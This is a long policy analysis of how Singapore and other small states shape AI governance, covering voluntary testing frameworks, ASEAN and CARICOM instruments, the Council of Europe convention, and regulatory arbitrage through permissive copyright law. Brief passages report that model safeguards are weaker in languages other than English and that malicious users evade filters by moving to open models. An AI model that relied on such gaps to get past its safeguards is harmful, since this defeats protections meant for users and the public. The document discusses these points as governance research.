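International standards could give Singapore more influence. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that oversees standards, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). They put it to the standards bodies ISO and IEC, where each participating country has one vote, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. A draft standard normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must also base their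 technical regulations for goods on suitable international standards where they exist. A voluntary testing method could therefore end up in other countries' laws.

The EU would be the hardest to influence this way. Schwab and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal give a company a legal presumption that it complies. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO text for this purpose, but they don't have to.

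### A safety institute and a research agenda

Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute in 2024. Later that year the institute became a founding member of an international network of similar bodies. The Singaporean and Japanese institutes led a joint test of how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A small country can contribute here because most testing is in English and large developers have less reason to check other languages.

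The institute cannot order a developer to do anything. Schwab and colleagues looked at safety and evaluation bodies in 11 jurisdictions, including Singapore's, and found that only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Singapore's 2023 AI strategy commits the government to testing the most advanced models, but developers have no duty to submit them.

In April 2025 Singapore also hosted a meeting of researchers, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It groups open research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It is based on the idea that companies and countries competing on capabilities can still gain from sharing some safety research. The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda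 and, like the handbook Singapore compiled with Rwanda, imposes no obligations.

### The brokerage argument

Ha-Chi Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that all this gives Singapore real power. Tran studies Singapore, South Korea and India as "technological swing states", which have advanced technology and useful ties to both Washington and Beijing.

Tran's argument begins with the opacity of AI models. Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, even with access to its code, and the tools meant to explain it can contradict one another. One image classifier mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the background. Companies also keep models closed for commercial reasons, and governments for security reasons, so Tran expects the opacity to last.

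If people cannot inspect a model's reasoning, they have to judge the model by procedures such as tests, audits and documentation. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after staged trials without always knowing how the drugs work. Authority then moves from the engineers who built the model to the institutions that check it.

The US–China rivalry makes those institutions more valuable. Neither government can reliably verify the other's claims about its AI, but both might trust a third party. Singapore works with each power on particular subjects without joining either bloc, an approach Tran calls "selective alignment". Singapore can change partners more easily than South Korea, whose chip companies have expensive factories in China and depend on American equipment. Because others need its checks, Singapore gains a say in what the checks should cover.

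Opacity is the best-supported part of this argument. There is much less evidence that authority has shifted to certifiers. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in the jurisdictions they studied. Ninety let organisations assess themselves and only 30 let an independent third party do it, with some provisions allowing both. So far, most of the authority has stayed with the companies that build or use the models. AI Verify follows the same pattern, since the bank in Manila ran its own test. IMDA's 2024 framework presents accredited testers as a future step.

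Singapore would have practical difficulty inspecting rival powers' models. An inspector needs close access to a model to verify a claim about a dangerous capability, and a government that will not show a model to its rival may not show it to a small country that the rival can pressure. American trust in Singapore is also limited, since Washington put the country on its November list of places where chips may be diverted. Even Singapore's agreement with Anthropic gives the country no right to inspect.

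Tran also argues that Singapore's certifications carry authority across the region because so much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres. That doesn't follow, because carrying a Jakarta bank's traffic gives Singapore no say in how the bank tests its software. Singapore also limits how many data centres it will host. Tran is more cautious in the conclusion and doesn't claim a direct link between a country's place in a network and its leverage.

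### Who has adopted Singapore's rules?

Tran writes that industry consortia have adopted the 2019 framework as a template, and that Singapore is a "rule-shaper rather than a rule-taker". But the paper does not test whether anyone abroad changed what they do as a result, and publishing a framework counts as rule-making only if they did.

The best evidence of Singapore's influence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its digital ministers endorsed a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024, at a meeting that Singapore chaired. The guide covers the same four subjects as Singapore's 2019 framework, and a 2025 supplement on generative AI covers the same nine subjects as Singapore's 2024 framework. Allen and colleagues also see Singapore's influence in the ASEAN guide. Singapore succeeded despite competition from EU officials, who had been encouraging Asian governments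 to follow Europe's stricter approach.

However, the ASEAN guide is voluntary, and member states can set their own rules. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk. Vietnamese officials may have taken some of their vocabulary from Singapore's text, but Vietnam chose a legal form closer to the EU's.

Evidence from companies is weaker. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the AI Verify Foundation's leading members when it began, but membership does not show that a company tests its products with the toolkit. Users run AI Verify privately, so even IMDA may not know how many have finished a report or changed a system in response.

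Singapore's security labels for smart home devices are stronger evidence than AI Verify that other countries will accept its rules. Its Cyber Security Agency began rating products such as cameras and routers in 2020. It also made the lowest level compulsory for routers. Finland agreed to recognise the labels in 2021 and Germany in 2022, so a manufacturer with a Singaporean label can get one in those countries without repeating all the work. AI Verify has no equivalent agreement, partly because it has no pass mark for another country to recognise.

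On this evidence, Singapore has made rules in Southeast Asia, in the sense that other governments have adopted its text. Elsewhere it has developed useful methods, which it may yet turn into standards. The RSIS description of Singapore as a "norm-setter" is therefore more accurate for Southeast Asia than for the world as a whole.

### Where Singapore stands among twenty jurisdictions

Singapore has the fewest people of the 20 jurisdictions in the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official sources for instruments that define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks. They included statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills not yet passed, but left out defence.

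The researchers coded each relevant section of a text as one provision, recording who has the duty, how strong the wording is and whether the instrument is law. A language model helped find and code many of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the results for each country. The researchers also recorded when a full search found nothing.

The final sample has 101 instruments and 382 provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

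| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Provisions | Binding instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 2 |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | 3 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 2 |

Singapore has published many texts on AI, but few are binding. Schwab and colleagues group it with India as a country that publishes testing methods without requiring their use. It has provisions in all four areas they studied, though only one on assessing risks to society as a whole. Its March 2026 health guidelines are unusual because they call for evaluation of the underlying general-purpose model as well as the product built on it, but those provisions are not enforceable either.

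The paper's headline finding is that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its section on evaluation also lists Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law among the binding provisions that apply to developers. Either way, Singapore has no legal requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

The study has two important limits. The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They recorded what the texts require, not what happens in practice. For example, Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

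### The turn in 2026

In January 2025 Allen and colleagues saw no sign that Singapore would soon introduce a general AI law. The government's language has since changed. On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation in a post that AsiaOne reported. Teo wrote that passengers trust aircraft because of hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations, and that the industry could not have expanded without that assurance. She expected AI to need "similar set-ups" eventually. She did not announce a law, and AsiaOne reported that she acknowledged the safeguards were still taking shape and needed more research and testing.

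The comparison with aviation helps Singapore because it presents regulation as a condition of growth. But AI Verify is still far from aviation regulation. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, while AI Verify lets the company decide whether to release an AI system and whether to withdraw it.

Teo went further on 2 October, arguing that malicious users can get round companies' content filters, identity checks and pre-release tests by switching to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) lists the measures Teo wanted to add, including stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI.

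By 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day, the ministry said that existing guidelines apply to AI agents (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). Government agencies were also running trials of agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

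Singapore made its most ambitious proposal at the UN General Assembly on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports Balakrishnan's view that it is too late to ask for a pause in development, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. The proposal includes common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

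A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and creates a forum, leaving most of the detailed duties to later agreements. Governments began cooperating on climate change this way in 1992. The form suits a small state, which gets a seat in the forum while others write the details, and Singapore already has testing methods to offer. Balakrishnan also argued more broadly that, whatever a country's size, a world governed by rules is better than one governed by "hard, crude power" (AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

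But there is no treaty text to sign yet. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) describes the speech as a call for talks. Even the much weaker draft resolution of November divided the General Assembly's committee. A convention would also bind only the countries that ratified it.

The table sets out the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Binding law | Personal data law; a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates; provisions on particular uses of AI in road traffic and health products law |
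| Published but voluntary | The three model frameworks; AI Verify; health guidelines of March 2026 |
| Under study | Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses; safeguards and standards for AI agents |
| Only proposed | An international standard for testing generative AI; the UN framework convention |

Ordinary law fills some of the gaps. Allen and colleagues note that people can sue under general contract and negligence law if AI injures them or causes them financial loss, though Singapore has no product liability statute.

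### Do voluntary rules mainly serve industry?

Critics can make a good case that the AI Verify toolkit lets companies gain a reputation for responsibility without accepting any duty. Large technology companies belong to the foundation that maintains it, and the companies that use it choose the measures, judge the results and decide whether to publish them. Singapore also courts the same large companies in other ways, such as a copyright exception that helps developers train models. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to run the tests.

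A common argument is that other countries adopt Singapore's AI rules because they are voluntary. ASEAN works by consensus, and its members have very different legal systems and levels of income, so a binding text would probably have failed or taken many years. NIST could agree to map its framework to Singapore's because doing so did not bind the United States. A small ministry can use one chapter of a Singaporean framework and ignore the rest. Voluntary rules are also easy to correct, which helps when IMDA needs a new framework every couple of years.

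The reply explains how the texts spread, but not whether they protect anyone. Non-binding rules can change behaviour, and Schwab and colleagues give two examples. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose when customers are dealing with AI. The industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, banks treat the central bank's AI guidance as compulsory because ignoring it would put their licences at risk. The central bank already had power over those banks. Singapore has similar power over its own banks and hospitals, but none over the bank in Manila and very little over American and Chinese developers.

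Voluntary rules are therefore a reasonable way for Singapore to influence other governments, but they give it little control over companies. It could gain more control at home without passing a general AI law. Japan's government requires the generative AI it buys to be tested before release and again after any major update to the model. Singapore could similarly require companies selling AI to its ministries to submit an AI Verify report with a minimum result. This would bind only those suppliers, but it would give the toolkit the pass mark it lacks and other governments a definite standard to recognise.

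## Rule-making by groups of small states

Singapore can afford a regulator that writes testing toolkits and keeps them up to date, but most small states cannot, so they will have to work together if they want to write rules that others follow. Shareef's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* describes data-protection authorities in small island states with between one and five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. It argues that no island nation of a few hundred thousand people will ever audit one of the most advanced AI models alone, and that the realistic alternative is to share capacity through bodies such as the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission.

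### What governments can pool

Drafting is the easiest work for small states to share, because one team can write a clause on automated decisions for fifteen parliaments. From 2008 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ran an EU-funded project that wrote model laws on privacy, electronic commerce and cybercrime for 15 Caribbean countries. A model law saves lawyers' time, but each country's cabinet and parliament still has to find time to pass it. Barbados did not pass its data-protection law until 2019, and Jamaica followed in 2020 and Guyana in 2023. By then the GDPR was the obvious text to copy.

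Sharing experts would help more. A specialist who has examined a lender's software for Grenada could then examine the same product for Dominica. The specialist's legal powers would determine what they could do about a bad result, and the Eastern Caribbean has tried two arrangements for shared regulation. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank supervises banks in eight countries and territories under nearly identical laws. The region's telecommunications authority, ECTEL, mostly advises its five members, whose national regulators issue and enforce licences.

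An AI body with powers like the central bank's could therefore supply enforcement staff, which groups of states usually cannot, but getting governments to agree to it would be difficult. The eight governments share a currency, so a failing bank on one island endangers the others. An unfair hiring tool in Saint Lucia doesn't harm Grenada, so Grenada's ministers have less reason to give up control over such tools.

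Joint purchasing could give small governments some of the leverage they lack as single customers. Shareef writes that a small state buying a national digital identity system may have only two credible suppliers, and that its contract is negligible to a global company. If ten governments each planned to spend $400,000 on software that checks benefit claims, they could offer a joint contract of $4 million. That would still matter little to Microsoft, but a smaller supplier would want it, and the governments could require one set of test results for all ten.

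Shareef has proposed five requirements that would fit into such a contract:

- The system keeps tamper-evident logs and lets citizens see how it used their data.
- Every automated decision comes with an explanation and a human reviewer who can overturn it.
- The supplier announces in advance any change to the model that alters who qualifies.
- Citizens' data stays in the country, and a third party holds a copy of the model for release under agreed conditions.
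- The supplier lists its sources of training data, its subcontractors and the countries they work in.

Shareef's paper won a prize at an ITU conference in 2026, but it is not an ITU standard. Shareef concedes that small contracts give regulators little leverage. Eastern Caribbean governments have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s, which shows that they can run a common tender. Medicines are an easier case, though, because every island can use the same tablets, while rules on benefits differ between islands.

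Small states cannot match the size of the EU's market by pooling their own. CARICOM's 15 members have about 19 million people, roughly 4% of the EU's population, and most of them live in Haiti. A developer that would not redesign a product for Barbados is unlikely to redesign it for CARICOM.

### The AI Playbook for Small States

The largest joint project so far is the handbook that Singapore compiled with Rwanda. In October 2022 Singapore added a digital branch, Digital FOSS, to the Forum of Small States so that officials could share experience on subjects such as data and AI. Members said they wanted a collection of what other governments had done. Singapore's IMDA asked all members about their difficulties, and the two governments launched the handbook on 22 September 2024 during the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, allAfrica reported.

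Another 24 countries contributed or gave feedback, ranging from Switzerland, Denmark and New Zealand to Lesotho, Timor-Leste and Suriname. So did the ITU and the UN Development Programme. Including the two compilers, 26 countries took part, in a forum of 108.

The four chapters cover people and infrastructure, the use of AI, trust, and international cooperation. Much of the advice concerns economic development. IMDA suggests that governments rent cloud services for ordinary work and build their own data centres only for needs such as national security. It also suggests that they choose a few priority industries and run pilot projects in public services. Rwanda, with about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, described chatbots that help call-centre nurses decide which patients need urgent care. Rwanda had adapted a World Economic Forum framework to govern the chatbots. Finland described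 a trial in which officials used generative AI to help draft legislation, with the EU's Data Act as test material.

IMDA suggests relying first on existing laws, as Mauritius and Rwanda largely do, and adding industry guidelines for issues specific to AI. The playbook gives less help with enforcement. The chapter on trust has five national examples: two from Singapore, two from New Zealand and one from Malta about AI teaching in schools. None describes a regulator investigating a company or ordering it to change a system.

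The testing tools in that chapter, AI Verify and the generative AI toolkit Project Moonshot, are both Singapore's own. They are free, so including them is not much of a sales pitch, but it means the playbook partly spreads Singapore's methods. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states* (2024) calls the playbook another set of "best practices" guidelines, in keeping with Singapore's pro-business approach.

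IMDA called the playbook a "living document" and promised periodic updates. No second edition was known as of December 2026, and the 2024 text is now out of date on most topics that matter to regulators, including AI agents. Singapore continues to run one-week courses for senior and mid-level officials, in which more than 25 countries had taken part by the time of the launch. UNDP, which contributed to the playbook, published the closest thing to a sequel, *Small States, Big Signals*, in July 2026. It draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories and, like the playbook, proposes no common regulatory model.

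The playbook could fairly be judged by how many governments have changed a law, a contract or a test because of it, though nobody appears to have counted. It may well have added to officials' knowledge, but it has not yet produced a rule.

### The Caribbean's frameworks

Caribbean governments have had regional advice on AI since 2021, when UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced a *Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap* with Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission. According to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, the roadmap went through extensive regional consultation and was updated in 2024. It takes the same general approach as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and both are voluntary.

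CARICOM has taken a common position on one AI subject, autonomous weapons. In 2023 its members adopted a declaration supporting negotiations on a binding treaty. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body in Port of Spain, leads the regional work on civilian AI. *Engaging the Caribbean* (Cassimire, 2024) lists harmonised policy and representation at international meetings among the CTU's tasks. The CTU set up an AI task force in 2025 under Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies who had served on the UN advisory body that counted the 118 absent countries. The task force published an interim report that December, and the CTU launched the final one at a forum in Trinidad on 23 and 24 July 2026.

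The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* describes the report as the region's first AI framework, but this overlooks UNESCO's. The 36-member task force made seven recommendations, which cover governance, infrastructure, the economy, skills, the public sector, climate and disaster resilience, and regional leadership in trade and standards. The emphasis on disasters is sensible in a region prone to hurricanes, and an EU template would not have included it.

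In slides from April 2026, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2026) told governments that CARICOM was the only comparable bloc without a collective AI instrument. This claim was too strong, because the 18 members of the Pacific Islands Forum did not adopt their first common position until September 2026. The slides' list of ten instruments, from the EU's AI Act to the G20's principles, also makes CARICOM look further behind than it is. Only the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention are binding in form, and the convention is not yet in force.

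The more useful idea in the slides is a set of regional oversight bodies that would pool regulatory talent no single member could afford. Governments would have to accept regional oversight, which they have avoided in most fields. Under CARICOM's treaty, a regional decision does not create rights or duties in national courts until each member has completed its own constitutional procedures. CARICOM leaders approved a roadmap for a "single ICT space", a common market in digital services, in February 2017, and nearly ten years later the CTU is still arguing for a structured regional framework on AI.

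There is political interest. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, told CARICOM's leaders in February 2026 that control of standards and algorithms now shapes national security and policy autonomy, according to Our Today's *Holness calls for strategic recalibration at CARICOM's 50th Heads of Government Meeting* (2026). But the task force's report was still five months away, so the leaders had nothing to adopt.

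The only binding rules are national laws on personal data. None of the four countries below had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025.

- **Jamaica** has the most complete arrangements. Its Data Protection Act took effect in December 2023, has a commissioner to enforce it, and gives people rights over automated decisions. A national AI task force, appointed in 2023, has given the government policy recommendations, which bind nobody.
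- **Trinidad and Tobago** created a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence in May 2025. Its Data Protection Act dates from 2011, but successive governments have brought only parts of it into force. A resident therefore has a minister for AI and very little data law to rely on.
- **Barbados** has a data-protection act that follows the GDPR closely and has been in force since 2021, with a commissioner. Like Mauritius, it can deal with some AI complaints under that law.
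- **Guyana** passed its data-protection law in 2023, also on European lines. Its oil income makes it the member best able to pay for engineers, if it chooses to.

The regional documents and the national laws have different sources as well as different force.

| Document | Legal force | Main outside source |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO roadmap (2021, updated 2024) | Voluntary | UNESCO's work on AI ethics |
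| CARICOM declaration on autonomous weapons (2023) | Political commitment | International humanitarian law |
| CTU task force report (July 2026) | Recommendations | Compared with EU, African Union, ASEAN and other instruments |
| National data-protection laws | Binding, though only partly in force in Trinidad and Tobago | Mostly European and British law |

ECLAC reports that the Commonwealth is also developing a framework for sovereign AI strategy. It may be influential in the Caribbean, where 11 of the 16 states are Commonwealth members. A ministry with two people working on AI could spend most of a year answering consultations on such frameworks. It would probably gain more from one short regional text that gave the existing data commissioners the same powers over automated decisions.

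### Pacific principles

Pacific leaders agreed on principles before starting work on a framework. PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026) reports that they endorsed the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles at a meeting in Palau. The principles are meant to guide a Pacific AI governance framework that leaders will consider in 2027. The headline is premature, because until then companies and ministries have nothing to comply with.

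The Forum's leaders jointly made the usual calls for transparency and human oversight, but they also asked for protection of Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge, which no outside text would have included. The EU's AI Act, for example, offers little to a community whose songs or medicinal knowledge end up in training data. Because the Forum includes Australia and New Zealand, its position is not purely that of small states, but their regulators could lend staff, which makes it more likely that the framework will have people to run it.

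### A treaty short of four ratifications

The most ambitious instrument open to small states is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, and adopted it on 17 May 2024. Irish Tech News lists the 11, which include Costa Rica and Uruguay but no African, Caribbean or Pacific island state. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

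The convention requires its parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, keep records and give people a way to contest harmful decisions. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention does not impose fines, but a conference of the parties reviews each country's implementation.

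On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. Fourteen have fewer than ten million people: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and its ratification covers Estonia and the other member states. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so an Estonian firm should notice little difference.

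The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have fewer than 600,000 people between them, could therefore bring the convention into force together with the EU. It would apply from the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of the five ratified at the end of December 2026, it would apply from 1 April 2027.

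No outside party is stopping these countries from ratifying the treaty, so the delay suggests that small states find it easier to help write a treaty than to carry it out. One minister can sign it, but ratification means checking national law, going through parliament, and then having officials who can assess the government's own AI systems. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway may also prefer to wait until they have adopted the EU's AI Act, which would meet most of the treaty's requirements.

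### Seats at the UN and signatures in New Delhi

Small states have had more success in shaping the design of UN institutions. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that set up both the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. The resolution allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality, so the United States and China cannot fill the panel with their own experts. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue.

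These are real gains, and they were won by votes. But the resolution limits the panel to reports that do not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. The panel cannot require developers to provide information. Its most direct value to a small state is free expertise, since a ministry in Praia can read the same assessment as one in Washington.

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact had the widest support. By Shareef's count, 92 countries and international organisations, including the Maldives, endorsed it after the February 2026 summit, the first in its series held in the Global South. The United States and China both endorsed it, although the United States had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. The declaration's commitments are voluntary, which helps explain why so many endorsed it.

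The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is likewise voluntary and promises affordable access to basic AI resources. Looking back in December, Shareef found that South Asia had "more declarations than institutions". The Maldives, for example, was still waiting for its AI bill.

### How far votes give influence

A group of small states can decide a close vote. CARICOM has 14 votes in the General Assembly, about 7% of the total, though its members have roughly 0.2% of the world's people. November's draft resolution on AI governance would have failed if 14 countries had changed sides in committee. Small states can also get their concerns into agreements that large states sign, as island countries did with the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

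One objection to rule-making by groups of small states is that it doesn't constrain the companies that build AI models. Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's version, which argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. Leicht concludes that other countries should concentrate on how AI is used within their own borders. The climate example partly supports Leicht, since the island states won agreement to their temperature goal but the large emitters went on emitting.

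The objection holds for the training and release of advanced models, where a small state's vote has changed nothing so far. It is much weaker for rules about things the voting states control themselves. If Iceland ratifies the Council of Europe's convention, an Icelander who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm could rely on it even if the United States never ratifies. The same goes for what ministries buy. Schwab and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that countries without leading developers cannot write treaties that constrain those developers but can build the practical systems that support such agreements, including tests and ways to report incidents.

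Small states can also gain influence beyond their votes through expertise and by chairing negotiations. Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and their revision in 2024. Wording from the principles, including the definition of an AI system, has since informed the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act. Slovakia's own account in the playbook plays up its role, and chairing a meeting is not the same as writing its text. Still, the definition now helps decide which companies the AI Act covers, a practical effect that the New Delhi Declaration does not have.

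Singapore, which has proposed a UN convention on AI safety, is also trying to involve technology companies directly. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a compact on common norms between governments, technology firms and the wider international community, and said small states must have a say in it, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026). A company has no reason to care how Barbados votes at the UN, but it might care if all CARICOM members refused to buy systems without test results. To do that, the members would first have to agree on a single tender.

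## Regulatory arbitrage and the conditions for an AI haven

Most small states lack the expertise to write rules that others follow, but they can offer companies lighter rules by passing a short law. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article from the United Nations University, its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, expects that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, much as merchants once avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He names no developer that has done so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI made the same prediction in March 2025, when it warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with little oversight.

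### Five premises

The prediction depends on five premises:

1. The strict rules cost a company enough to matter.
2. The company can move the regulated activity.
3. The strict state's law stops applying after the move.
4. The host country gains from the activity and can supply what it needs, such as electricity, engineers, courts and banks.
5. Larger powers tolerate the arrangement.

The premises of regulatory arbitrage fit some AI activities better than others. A company can change its legal home in a few days, but moving a research team takes months, and the company may lose some researchers. Training a large model takes a data centre, though the finished model fits on a few disks and can run anywhere with suitable chips. Customers hardly move at all. A country could therefore be a haven for registering AI companies without being a practical place to train models.

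### When would a company move?

A company gains by moving if the compliance cost it saves exceeds the cost of moving plus the expected loss of market access:

*S > M + p × L*

Here *S* is the compliance cost saved, *M* is the cost of moving, *p* is the chance that the company loses access to the strict market, and *L* is the profit it would lose there.

The numbers below are invented and cover five years. Each company registers in a haven, keeps selling in Europe and stops complying with the EU's AI Act.

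| | Large developer | Small app firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (*S*) | €300 million | €150,000 |
| Cost of registering abroad (*M*) | €5 million | €30,000 |
| European profit at risk (*L*) | €10 billion | €200,000 |
| Result if the chance of losing access is 25% | Loses about €2.2 billion | Gains €70,000 |
| Chance at which the move stops paying | 3% | 60% |

The developer should stay because the European market is worth far more to it than the cost of compliance. The small firm gains by leaving unless it has more than a 50% chance of losing its European customers, and regulators are less likely to notice it.

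But the small firm is breaking the law, because the Act covers AI sold in Europe wherever the seller is based. If both companies kept obeying the Act after moving, they would save almost nothing, so neither should move. Lawful arbitrage is possible only when a rule depends on where an activity happens. The formula also leaves out fines, which make ignoring the Act less attractive, and low taxes in the haven, which could justify a move that lighter AI rules alone would not.

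### Training under permissive copyright law

Copyright offers the best opening for lawful arbitrage, because a country's copyright law mostly covers copying on its own territory. Training a model involves copying millions of works onto the developer's machines. A developer could train in a permissive country and sell the model in a strict one, as long as the strict country does not treat the model itself as an illegal copy.

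Singapore is one of the permissive countries. Its Copyright Act 2021, in force since November of that year, lets anyone copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes training AI, even for profit and without the owner's permission. The user must have lawful access to the works, so a company cannot bypass a newspaper's paywall. Once it subscribes, however, a contract term that forbids the analysis has no effect.

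These conditions would not have spared Anthropic one of the largest copyright settlements in AI so far, the $1.5 billion it agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Singapore's copyright exception does not protect a company that knowingly copies from such a source.

No developer is known to have moved its training to Singapore because of the country's copyright exception. Chips and electricity make up most of the cost of training, and Singapore's limit on data centres leaves little room for large training runs. Japan has had a similarly broad exception since 2019 and has far more room. Singapore's exception probably helps developers who are already there, such as the team behind SEA-LION, more than it attracts new ones.

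The clearest test of training abroad is a UK case in which the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, which covers some goods made lawfully abroad. It argued that making the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

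The High Court rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. According to *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025), the court accepted that the rule can cover something intangible, such as a model. But it found that Stable Diffusion does not store Getty's photographs and so is not a copy of them.

Stability's win does not establish that offshore training is safe. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later clarified in an order that the court had not ruled on the training claim. The judge also let Getty appeal on the import argument. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could infringe copyright by importing into the UK a model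 trained under Singapore's exception.

Other courts are looking at what a model contains or produces. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court follows it, a developer could not escape liability for answers by training the model elsewhere.

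The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act's preamble applies this duty regardless of where developers train their models. Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law itself covers training outside the EU.

Training in the United States has become riskier for some developers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from the Westlaw database. More rulings like this would make training in a permissive country more attractive.

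### El Salvador's protections for developers

El Salvador, with about six million people, comes closer than any other small state in this comparison to being an AI haven by law. Its *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), in force since March 2025, promises "adequate protections" to companies that want to work on AI there. Article 19 lists five protections, each with conditions.

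| Protection | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Courts should avoid orders that limit the use of publicly accessible data for AI | The use respects intellectual property, privacy and other law |
| No liability for research, experiments and sandbox tests | No commercial release and no direct interference with users' rights |
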